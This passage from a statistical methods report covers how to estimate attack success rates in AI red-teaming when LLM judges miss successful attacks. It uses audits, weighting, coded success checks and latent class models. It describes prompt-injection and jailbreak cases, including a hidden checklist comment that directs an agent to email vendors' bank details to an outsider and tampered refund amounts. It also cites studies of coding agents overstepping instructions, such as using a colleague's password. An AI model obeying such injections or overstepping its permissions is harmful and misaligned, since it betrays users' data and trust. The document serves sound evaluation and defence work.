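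Suppose instead that the reviewers find no successes in the 500 unflagged runs. The Begg–Greenes estimate is then zero misses and a sensitivity of 1, but the audit cannot justify so strong a conclusion. If a share m of the unflagged runs are successes, a random sample of n runs contains none of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

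m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 500 runs the bound is about 0.6%, so the 9,800 runs the judge passed could include up to 59 misses. The true rate could then be as high as 2.1%, and the judge's sensitivity as low as 0.72.

Reviewers can miss successes too, which weakens the bound. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) allows for this in planning a similar search. If a reviewer recognises a share r of the successes, the probability of finding none becomes (1 − m·r)ⁿ. The table shows how many runs reviewers must read, without finding a success, to rule out a given share of misses.

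| Share of misses to rule out | Misses that share would mean among 9,800 runs | Reviews if r = 1 | Reviews if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 98 | 299 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 49 | 598 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 3,744 |

Developers of well-defended systems need large audits to show that their attack success rates are very low. If the judge flags none of the 10,000 runs and the audit of 500 finds no successful attacks, the evaluator can say that the true rate is below about 0.6%, however poor the judge is. But the evaluator could have reached the same bound by reading 500 random runs without a judge. Claiming a rate below 0.1% this way requires reading about 3,000 runs.

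The bound applies to the runs in the test, even if many of them are variants of the same few attacks, because the reviewers drew their sample at random from those runs. It doesn't extend to kinds of attack that nobody tried.

### Why labels on flagged outputs cannot reveal misses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is one of the largest human checks of jailbreak judges, and it shows how much the results depend on which outputs people label. The researchers asked whether judges stay accurate when attacks distort a model's output, when different models write in different styles, and when the harm is harder to recognise, all of which happen in real red teaming. Propaganda, for example, can be subtler than explicit violence.

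They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five attacks against four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. One attack repeats the request. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply by complying, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling of the request up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful.

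People then rated outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. The raters judged whether the model complied, so an output could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers rated 2,370 of the 6,642 outputs themselves and hired raters for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

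Of the 6,642 outputs, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The second version of the paper still gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts work out to 21.6% and 78.4%. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that higher ratings on the 1-to-5 scale were less common.

The researchers tested four published judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests, and 58% of the time on those of the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output from Llama higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy either, since on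 some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

One automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongReject, had already flagged all 6,642 outputs. The researchers explain that most attack attempts fail, so labelling unflagged outputs would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. This is sensible for studying false alarms, but it produces verification bias in both directions.

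The four judges' specificity looks lower than it is, because the labelled set's only harmless outputs are ones that a judge had already wrongly flagged. Suppose StrongReject flags 2% of all harmless outputs, and another judge wrongly flags half of those but only 1% of the rest. The second judge's specificity is 0.50 on the labelled set and about 0.98 on all outputs. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult outputs, and the same judges would do better on a test that included ordinary refusals.

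The other judges' measured sensitivity may be too high, because the set contains no harmful output that StrongReject missed. If they tend to miss the same outputs, the test leaves out many of their misses. StrongReject would have a sensitivity of 1 on this set no matter how many successful attacks it had missed.

The paper's correction has the same limit. It multiplies the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, as Gao also recommends. On the smallest model, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of the attacks compared to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms, but what remains is

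p × precision = Se·α,

the share of attacks that succeeded and that the judge caught. It equals the true rate only if the judge misses nothing, and is otherwise too low. In the example of 10,000 runs, 2% × 0.75 gives 1.5%, the same figure as checking the flagged runs alone. Reviewers of those 200 flagged runs would see exactly the same evidence in all three of these cases:

| Misses among 9,800 unflagged runs | Rate corrected by precision | True rate | Sensitivity | Successes expected in an audit of 500 |
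|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 98 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.60 | 5 |
| 1,350 | 1.5% | 15.0% | 0.10 | 69 |

By contrast, the labelled replies that Gao used included unflagged ones, which made each judge's misses visible.

Precision matters even more for best-of-many rates, which count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one reply to a request. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked at least once is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. This reduces false alarms, although a judge that misinterprets a request may make the same error on every reply. It does not help when an attack succeeded but the judge flagged none of the replies.

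The researchers' budget argument does not rule out a small audit. If they had spent 300 of their 6,642 labels on random unflagged outputs and found nothing harmful, they could have concluded that less than 1% of those outputs were harmful. That would still be a weak result for Best-of-N, because with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 requests, a 1% rate would mean up to about 10,000 missed successes, more than the number of outputs people labelled.

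### Weighting each checked run

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer as Begg–Greenes by a different route, and it is easier to use when runs have many different chances of selection. Each checked run stands for itself and for similar runs that nobody checked. If a run had a probability π of entering the audit, it gets a weight of 1/π. The estimated true rate is

α = (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

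where N is the number of runs in the test, the sum covers the checked runs, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, every flagged run has a weight of 1 and every audited unflagged run a weight of 9,800/500, or 19.6. The successes add up to 150 × 1 + 5 × 19.6 = 248, as before. In Arifin and Yusof's simulations, too, weighting and Begg–Greenes gave the same estimates.

An evaluator can check suspicious runs more often, for instance by giving runs with a high judge score a 50% chance of review and the rest a 1% chance. But a success with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 successes if reviewers find it and as none if they don't, so very unequal weights make the estimate erratic. Every run must also have some chance of selection, because if reviewers never read the runs with the lowest scores, no weight can account for the successes among them.

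Augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW, reduces the noise by adding a prediction for every run. Let mᵢ be the predicted probability that run i succeeded, which might come from a second judge or from a model trained on older labels. The estimate is

α = (1/N) · [ Σ mᵢ + Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ ].

The first sum covers all the runs and the second only the checked ones. The evaluator starts from the predictions, then uses the audit to measure how far off they are. Suppose the model predicts that 0.2% of the unflagged runs are successes, but the true share is 1%. It predicts 19.6 successes among the 9,800 runs and one among the 500 in the audit. The reviewers find five, four more than predicted. Each of those four has a weight of 19.6, so the correction adds 78.4, and the total is again 98.

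The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, because the audit's selection probabilities are known. Good predictions make the estimate more precise by keeping the differences Y − m small, but bad predictions can make it less precise than simple weighting. If the evaluator fits the prediction model to the same labels used to correct it, the model's errors will look too small. A common solution is to split the audited runs into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. AIPW is closely related to prediction-powered inference, and becomes the basic form of that method when every run has the same chance of review and m is the judge's verdict.

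### Dividing the audit budget

Since reviewers can read only so many runs, the evaluator has to decide how many should be flagged ones. A standard rule in survey sampling, known as Neyman allocation, sets the number of reviews in each group in proportion to

N·√[q(1 − q)],

where N is the number of runs in the group and q the share of them that are successes. This comes to 200 × 0.433 = 87 for the flagged runs in the example and 9,800 × 0.0995 = 975 for the unflagged ones. About 92% of the reviews should therefore go to unflagged runs, even though only one in a hundred of them is a success. With 700 reviews, that means 57 flagged runs and 643 unflagged ones.

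The gain over the original audit is small, with the 95% margin of error on the true rate shrinking from ±0.83 to ±0.75 percentage points. Drawing 700 runs at random, without using the judge's verdicts, would give ±1.11 points. A developer may well prefer to read all 200 flagged runs anyway, to find out which attacks worked and fix the weaknesses. The most important thing is that unflagged runs make up a substantial share of the runs reviewed.

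The rule depends on q, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. A small pilot audit can supply a first estimate, but if it finds no successes among 50 unflagged runs, that estimate is zero, and the rule assigns no further reviews to the group where the misses are. Using an upper bound for q is safer, since the bound is still about 6% after 50 reviews without a success.

Sorting the unflagged runs by suspicion can help much more. Suppose a second judge flags 300 of the 9,800 runs, and these contain 80 of the 98 misses. With 500 reviews, the rule assigns about 122 to those 300 runs and 378 to the other 9,500. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 42 to 23. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 9,500 runs that neither judge flagged. The 378 reviews of those runs would find less than one success on average. They are the evaluator's only source of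 information about attacks that both judges miss, but they are easy to cut because they so rarely find anything.

### When people check what looks suspicious

Many organisations already read some unflagged runs, usually because a user complained or an engineer noticed something odd. These checks are useful for finding attacks, but they can give badly wrong estimates of how many there are. Suppose users report 100 of the 9,800 unflagged runs, and 30 of those 100 are successful attacks. Begg–Greenes would apply the 30% to all the unflagged runs and estimate 2,940 misses, when the true number is 98. Its assumption fails here because users reported those runs for visible damage, which the judge's verdict does not record.

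The bias can also make the estimate too low if reviewers avoid very long runs and agents do most of their damage in those runs. Incident reports have a similar gap, since they leave out attacks that nobody notices.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) suggests how large such an error can be. It examines a breast cancer test in which a doctor draws cells from a tumour with a thin needle. Doctors examined tissue from 139 of the 771 tumours that tested negative and found that 24 (17%) were cancerous. Applying that share to the other 632 tumours adds 109 missed cancers and reduces the test's estimated sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.86.

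But doctors generally ordered the tissue examination when a scan or a physical examination also looked suspicious. They followed another 472 of the negative tumours with scans over about 18 months and found one cancer, whereas a rate of 17% would have meant about 81. Follow-up scans are less reliable than tissue examination, but the researchers estimated the scans' sensitivity at about 0.85, which is too high to explain the gap. The correction almost certainly overestimated the missed cancers, because the tumours that doctors chose to examine were much more likely to be malignant. The scan results were in the records, so comparing tumours with similar scans could have removed part of this error.

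The same study illustrates differential verification bias, which occurs when different cases get different reference standards. An AI evaluator would introduce it by having experts read every flagged run in full while a cheaper language model skims the unflagged ones. Any successful attacks the language model missed would then count as failures, making the judge appear more sensitive than it is.

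Day and colleagues describe a prostate cancer trial in which men had three screening tests, and any positive result led to a biopsy. Of the men with three negative results, 220 had no biopsy and one did, because software had found a suspicious area on his scan. The Begg–Greenes method applies that one man's biopsy result to the other 220. If his biopsy is clear, it estimates that the three tests together missed no cancers in this group. If his biopsy finds cancer, it estimates that the other 220 all have cancer too. Day and colleagues therefore pass on the advice to biopsy a random share of people with negative results.

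Checking a randomly selected run is much easier for an AI evaluator than performing a biopsy is for a doctor. Incident reports can still be useful alongside the random sample. The evaluator can record which runs users reported, review all of those, and draw a random sample from the rest, using that sample to estimate the attack success rate among the unreported runs only.

Even a properly random audit can leave some runs undecided. Suppose reviewers cannot tell whether 20 of the 500 audited runs were successful attacks, perhaps because an attacker hid the evidence. Excluding those 20 gives an estimate of 102 misses, while counting them all as successes gives 490. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on the undecided runs.

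### Two audits that included unflagged runs

Mohl and colleagues were looking for flaws in benchmarks rather than successful attacks, but they also had to find rare events in long transcripts. They built scanners from two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find four kinds of flaw, including agents being able to see the correct answer and tools that don't work. To test the scanners, they aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark for each kind of flaw, then weighted each transcript by the number of transcripts it represented.

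The weights made a large difference. These are the results for the GPT-5.4 scanner:

| Flaw | Transcripts reviewed | Real flaws found | Flaws the scanner caught in the reviewed sample | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 333 of 1,081 | 62 | 52 (84%) | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 of 895 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) |
| Task open to guessing | 79 of 256 | 19 | 18 (95%) | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) |
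| Tool failure | 167 of 895 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) |

For unclear answer formats, the scanner caught 14 of the 20 flaws that people confirmed, but the six it missed represented many unreviewed transcripts. After weighting, the estimated share of flaws it caught was only about a quarter. For tool failures, a single miss lowered the estimate from 90% to 74%.

Mohl and colleagues calculated that they would need about 100 confirmed flaws for a useful estimate of a scanner's sensitivity. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding 100 by random sampling takes about 1,000 reviews. They reviewed extra flagged transcripts to reduce the number of reviews needed, but still found only 10 to 62 flaws of each kind. Successful attacks on a well-defended agent may be even rarer. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them less likely to notice flaws the scanners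 missed.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) hid the judge's verdict from their reviewer but checked far fewer runs. They studied coding agents that exceed their instructions, rather than attacks. In a continuation audit, one language model takes over a real coding session and leads the agent into a situation where it might overstep, such as finding a colleague's password after its own has stopped working. A judge then decides whether the agent overstepped.

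A person reviewed ten runs for each of three judges: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had not, and three borderline cases. Lim and Neo weighted the results by group size and reported a sensitivity of 1.00 for all three judges. Two runs were left out because the reviewer could not decide about them.

Finding no misses in three clear negatives is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% among such runs. The judge for the password scenario flagged between 1% and 6% of runs for each model, so missing a few percent of the rest could halve its sensitivity. Lim and Neo say they meant the review to detect serious faults in the judges, and that ten runs per judge are too few to put a tight limit on the error.

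## Building evaluations in which success can be checked directly

A random audit limits how many successful attacks a judge could have missed, but a tight limit requires people to read thousands of runs. An evaluator can avoid most of that reading by choosing attacks whose success a program can verify. If the attacker wants a payment to a particular account, for example, the program can search the payment records. For that goal, the check's sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so the reported rate differs from the true rate only by sampling error. The program also checks every run. If it finds no successes in 10,000 runs, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, compared with 0.6% for an audit of 500 runs that finds none.

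*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks mainly check attack success directly, by matching text in the agent's tool calls or in the state of its environment. One of the four is *AgentDojo*, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Direct checks can still give misleading results if the test is poorly designed.

### Turning the attacker's goal into a condition

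In Shaw's example, a user asks an agent to open a checklist and confirm that each vendor on it is in a database. A hidden comment in the checklist tells the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. The user's task already requires database queries, so only the email is evidence of a successful attack. The success condition is therefore a call to the email tool with the attacker's domain in the recipient field. This condition ignores the email's content, so it would also count a message without the bank details.

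An evaluator needs four steps to get from such a condition to a meaningful rate:

1. **Confirm that the attack reached the agent.** Shaw's software requires an exact location for the injected text, such as a named file, and refuses to start if the location does not exist. It also rejects an injection in a file that the user's task gives the agent no reason to read. Afterwards, the log shows whether the agent opened the file.
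2. **Confirm that the agent is capable.** Shaw first gives each model ten trivial tasks that require tools. A more specific test is to ask the agent directly to do what the attacker wants.
3. **Confirm that the condition is false without an attack.** *MetaPI* discards any attack whose success condition already holds in a normal run.
4. **Test the condition after the attack.** The program examines the arguments of the agent's tool calls or the resulting state.

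Some conditions can occasionally hold by chance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, counts an injected translation request as successful if the reply is not in English. It runs the same model on clean documents and subtracts the rate at which the condition holds there. If that rate is b and failed attacks behave like clean runs, the Rogan–Gladen formula with perfect sensitivity gives

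α = (p − b) / (1 − b).

Subtraction alone gives a slightly low answer: with p = 20% and b = 5%, it gives 15% rather than 15.8%.

Measured success can also depend on whether an evaluation checks the agent's actions or the resulting state. *MetaPI* counts a harmful tool call as soon as the agent requests it with the right arguments, even if the call never runs. *INFUSE* inspects the test machine before shutting it down for evidence such as stolen files or changed credentials. A state check leaves out attempts that a permission error stopped, but it can miss damage that the agent later undoes.

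### Shaw's audit of a benchmark

The benchmark that Shaw audited inserted an injection only if a free-text description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. If the wording differed, the benchmark skipped the injection without reporting an error. This happened with 39 of the 43 attacks, so the agent read default content instead, and the benchmark in effect tested one fixed injection dozens of times.

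The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever it used the tool for. In the vendor example, an agent that ignored the hidden comment and queried the database for the user would count as compromised. To measure the effect, Shaw ran 43 attacks in a corrected test environment under six combinations of model and defence, then scored all 258 runs both by tool name and by the arguments passed to the tool. The success rate was 21.7% (56 runs) by tool name and 1.2% (3 runs) by arguments. Judged against the stricter argument check, the tool-name check missed no successful attacks, but its specificity was only 0.79 and about 95% of its flags were false alarms.

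The largest change was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The original benchmark had reported a success rate of 62.8% against it, but none of the 43 attacks succeeded in the corrected environment. The logs and the capability test distinguish several explanations for a low rate:

| Evidence | Explanation | Example from Shaw's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the source of the injection | The attack did not reach the agent | Llama 3.1 8B, 2 of 43 attacks |
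| The model fails trivial tool tasks | Incapacity | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which failed all ten |
| The agent read the injection and can use tools, but the condition is false | Resistance | Llama 3.1 8B, 41 of 43 attacks |
| The condition is true | Successful attack | GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, 1 of 43 attacks |

Shaw calls the security of the Qwen model "unmeasurable rather than secure". The model wrote ordinary text where it should have made tool calls, so no attack that required a tool could succeed. Gemma 4 12B appeared unable to use tools because the original benchmark's tasks referred to files that did not exist, but it passed all ten of Shaw's capability tasks.

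Llama's zero successes in 43 attacks are weak evidence of security, since the 95% interval extends to 8.2%. The attacks were also subtle, multi-step and not adapted to the model, so Shaw warns that a cruder or better-optimised attack might succeed. The original benchmark saved only percentages, so nobody can re-score its runs. Some of the 62.8% may have been real successes of the one crude injection that it delivered.

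Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a similar problem in Agent Security Bench. That benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen for its task, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose its own tools, with the attacker's among the options, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

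The scoring errors in both audits inflated the attack success rate, so they are not evidence that benchmarks often miss successful attacks. Failed delivery, however, can lower the rate. If only 4 of 43 injections reached an agent, and it obeyed all 4 but the other runs were harmless, its reported rate would be 9%.

Scoring attacks by the name of the tool the model calls can work if the user's task doesn't need the attacker's tool. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), the model called only the attacker's tool in between 97.5% and 100% of successful attacks. The paper compares success rates under two conditions. Also requiring the call to include every mandatory argument never changed which condition had the higher rate, but it reduced one difference on Llama 3.1 8B from 53 points to 43.

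### When the outcome is free text

An agent can leak a secret by paraphrasing it, and a program that searches for the exact words will miss the leak. *MetaPI* therefore uses a language model to judge such cases. Other evaluations combine programs and language models, and vary in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their 169 cases include attempts to make the agent transfer money or disable the firewall. An attack succeeds if the injected content influenced the run and the attacker's goal was achieved:

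Success = A × M,

where A is 1 if there was influence and M is 1 if the goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 reads the whole record and judges both. Where the goal leaves a concrete trace, the researchers also check the sent mail, the transaction records or the firewall's status. An agent's mere statement that it has made a transfer therefore doesn't settle the matter.

The success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The traces are good evidence about M, but A still depends on the judge's interpretation. The judge's instructions are also looser than the formula. The judge is told to count an attack as successful if the agent took "concrete steps" towards the goal, and to record separately whether the agent achieved it. Counting only the first answer would include unfinished attempts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge, which belongs to the same model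 family as one of the agents tested, may be biased.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the judge. It studies task tampering, in which an attacker corrupts the user's task instead of adding a new one. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of 899.99 dollars, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as 1,074.99. The agent has to use the refund tool either way, so only the amount it refunds shows whether the attack succeeded.

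In 52 of the 90 cases, the harm appears in a structured field, such as an amount or a recipient, and a program checks that field. In the other 38, the harm appears in text that the agent writes. A program extracts the relevant text, such as the body of an email, and Claude Sonnet 4 answers one yes-or-no question about it without seeing the rest of the run. The model answers three times and the majority answer is used, but the three answers will usually be the same because the model runs at its lowest randomness setting.

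The researchers also replaced each injection with a harmless marker to confirm that injected text reached the agent, and ran every task without an attack to confirm that the agent could complete it. Human reviewers of 89 runs agreed with 173 of 178 automatic scores (97.2%). That figure combines scores for the attack and for the user's task, so it doesn't measure how often the automatic checks detect successful attacks. If a check crashes, the software treats its condition as false, which could also hide successful attacks.

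An attack can fail without the agent recognising it, even when the attack reached the agent and the agent was capable of carrying it out. Without a defence, attacks succeeded at similar rates against GLM-5 (11.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.2%) in the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail. But Sonnet explicitly resisted the planted content in 44% of runs and GLM-5 in only 25%. In most of the other runs, the agent showed no visible reaction to it.

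*INFUSE* scored the same runs with both coded checks and a language model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent's model | Success rate, language model judge | Success rate, coded checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 19.6% | 15.4% |

The judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, 3.2%, but six models had lower rates than it under the coded checks. *INFUSE* warns against reading the 3.2% as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. The limit cannot explain the gap between the judge's rate and the coded checks' rate, since both methods scored the same runs. In at least 8% of those runs, the coded checks found a success that the judge did not, so either the judge missed those attacks or the checks raised false alarms.

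The judge also tended to miss successful attacks that human reviewers caught. The coded checks gave an even lower average, so they may miss more, but part of the difference is that the judge counts any influence on the agent's actions or decisions as success, while the checks require a concrete result such as a stolen file.

### Planting known successes

Researchers can also test a judge by taking a run whose outcome they have verified as correct, introducing a known error, and checking whether the judge flags it. Medical researchers do the same with spiked samples, to which they add the parasite or DNA that a test should detect. If the spiking worked, the share of spiked samples that test positive is the test's sensitivity.

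Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied this to agents that work with electronic health records. The study began with 193 runs that had passed both a benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. From these, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose, an order for the wrong patient, or an omitted laboratory check. Six open-weight language models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The main measure was

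Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | its correct original),

which is Youden's J for these pairs. Another 60 copies had harmless changes, such as reordered fields, to test whether the judges were reacting to the editing itself.

A judge's sensitivity depends heavily on how much of the run it sees. Many of the errors left the agent's final answer unchanged. Judges given only that answer had a Δ of −0.01 on these errors and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges were given the agent's actions and the health record's responses, Δ rose to 0.81 and false alarms fell to 7%.

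The study also found that the benchmark's coded grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The grader therefore caught none of the errors of that type and at most 91% of the 416 planted errors overall. If skipped checks made up half of all real errors, it would miss at least half of all real errors. Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of planted errors, which the researcher chooses, so separate figures for each type are more useful. Together, the language model judges and a rule-based checker that could consult the full health record caught 97% of the planted errors.

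Planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones, a form of what medical researchers call spectrum bias. Vital, Teixeira and colleagues explain one reason in *Detecting Leishmania in dogs* (2022). A spiked sample has had the parasite added to it, but a blood sample from an infected dog may contain none. They estimated that DNA tests detected only about half of infected dogs, probably because many of the samples contained no parasite DNA. If half the samples from infected dogs contain parasite DNA, a test that detects 95% of spiked samples will find only about 48% of infections.

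Agents' logs can have the same gap. A researcher who plants a harmful command in a log knows that the evidence is there, but a real agent might do damage through a program whose actions the log doesn't record. The planted cases would then measure how well a judge recognises recorded damage, and overstate the share of all damage that it finds. Starting from real runs makes planted cases more natural but doesn't remove this problem. In Ghafouri's study, 137 of the 193 originals came from real agents, but 32 of the 34 with medication orders were scripted.

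### Harms that the condition leaves out

The main objection to coded conditions is that they cover only the harms their developers foresaw. In the vendor example, the check detects the email with perfect sensitivity, but an agent might post the bank details on a public page instead. The condition would then be false, and it would be clear from the log that a capable agent had read the injection, so the run would look like resistance.

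Coded checks miss some successes on ordinary tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared them with expert reviews of web agents and found that the checks consistently underestimated the agents' success, while a GPT-4o judge usually overestimated it. *AgentDojo* had a similar fault in its checks of the user's task. One check for sending someone a summary required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent that sent the summary and a second message failed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such checks, along with injections that had overwritten information the agent needed, and the measured completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%. A check of an attacker's goal can be too narrow in the same way.

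An evaluator can cover more harms by listing what the agent should do instead of what it should not. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) subtracts the actions a task requires from those the agent took, and treats the rest as unnecessary or unauthorised. This would catch the public post even if no one had foreseen it, but it would also flag a harmless extra search. It would miss the inflated refund unless the list of required actions included the correct amount.

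Evaluators can correct some omissions later if they save the logs. Someone who discovers the public post can write a new condition and apply it to every earlier run, as Shaw did when re-scoring the 258 runs. To find such cases, evaluators can audit a random sample of the runs in which every condition was false.

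## Do different judges miss the same attacks?

A panel of judges can replace human labels only if the judges miss different attacks. A latent class model assumes their misses are independent, so if they all overlook the same kind of attack, the model's estimate leaves those attacks out.

### A blind spot that fits the model perfectly

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and that half of the 1,000 successes are invisible to all three judges, perhaps because the agent did the damage through a program whose actions its log doesn't record. Each judge catches 80% of the other 500 successes, independently of the others, and none ever raises a false alarm. The expected counts are:

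| Judges that flag the run | Runs | True outcomes | Outcomes according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 256 | 256 successes | 256 successes |
| Exactly two | 192 | 192 successes | 192 successes |
| Exactly one | 48 | 48 successes | 48 successes |
| None | 9,504 | 504 successes, 9,000 failures | 4 successes, 9,500 failures |

The true attack success rate is 10%, and each judge has a sensitivity of 0.4. The latent class model estimates a rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.8.

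A test of fit compares the number of runs with each pattern of verdicts to the number the model predicts. These numbers are identical in this example, so the model passes however many runs the evaluator collects. A fourth judge would supply more pattern frequencies than the model has parameters, which a test of fit needs, but the model would pass again if that judge missed the same attacks. Any number of the 9,500 runs judged to be failures could be successes without changing the counts, so every true rate from 5% to 100% fits the verdicts equally well.

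If no judge can see a share h of the successes, and the model is otherwise correct, the true rate is the model's estimate divided by 1 − h:

| Share of successes that no judge can see | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate when the model reports 5% | 5% | 6.7% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The two judges in the example tend to miss the same successful attacks. Each misses 60% of them, so if their misses were independent, they would miss 36% in common, but they miss 52% in common. Their misses have a correlation of 0.67, which an evaluator could calculate only by knowing which unflagged runs were successes.

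### When the model's classes are not the true outcomes

The model sorted the runs into "successes the judges can see" and "everything else", rather than true successes and failures. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, examines what happens when latent classes differ from the true ones. Building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, Spencer shows that the model's estimates of the judges' accuracy are then either correct or too high if two conditions hold. First, each judge must flag runs in the model's success class at least as often as runs in its failure class. Second, within each latent class, the judges' verdicts must be independent of the true outcome.

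The proof is short. Let w be the share of true successes that the model puts in its success class. A judge's true miss rate is then a weighted average:

P(miss | true success) = w·P(miss | success class) + (1 − w)·P(miss | failure class).

The judge leaves runs in the failure class unflagged at least as often as runs in the success class, so the average can't be lower than the model's miss rate, P(miss | success class). In the example, w is 0.5 and the true miss rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, three times the model's 0.2. The same argument applies to false alarms.

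Spencer compares the model with known outcomes in two real datasets. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment. In the other, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded questions about bad grades, and the researchers checked the answers against the registrar's records.

| Test or question | Miss rate according to the model | Miss rate against known outcomes |
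|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| "Did you ever receive a D or F?" | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| "What was your worst grade?" | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The survey has a blind spot much like the one in the example. Some graduates had forgotten a bad grade or did not want to admit it, and they probably gave the same false answer to each question. The published error rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had received a D or F, but the model would have estimated about 45%.

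The estimated rate can also be too high. In the hearing tests, the model estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, but the true share was 42%. Spencer's result covers only the error rates, so evaluators can't assume that a latent class estimate is a lower limit. The blind spot lowered the estimate in the first example because the judges never raised false alarms. If all the judges wrongly flagged the same harmless runs, the model would count those runs as successful attacks.

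Spencer also discusses criminal trials, where the trial judge and the jury base their verdicts on the same evidence. Researchers applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, using the two crimes as the two populations. In each trial, the judge had recorded what verdict he or she would have given. The researchers estimated that trial judges would have acquitted 1.2% of guilty defendants and that juries acquitted 19.2%. But "guilty" in the model may mean only that the evidence proved guilt. If a guilty defendant left little evidence, the trial judge and the jury would probably both acquit, and the model would count both verdicts as correct. The same can happen with AI judges that all read the same log, if the log leaves out what the agent did.

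### What tests of fit can detect

Most blind spots are probably partial. Suppose each of the three judges catches 80% of 500 easy successes and 20% of 500 hard ones, again independently and without false alarms. The true rate is still 10%, and each judge's overall sensitivity is 0.5. Applying the three-judge formulas to the expected counts gives an estimated rate of 5.8%, a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.994. Usually no more than one judge flags a hard success, so the model counts many of them as failures and the correct flags on them as false alarms.

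With three judges, the model again reproduces every count exactly. Adding a fourth judge of the same kind makes it possible to test the model. In 10,000 runs, the fitted values predict about 114 with exactly two flags, but the expected number is about 154, and an evaluator would probably notice the difference. In 1,000 runs, the numbers would be about 11 and 15, a difference that chance could easily explain.

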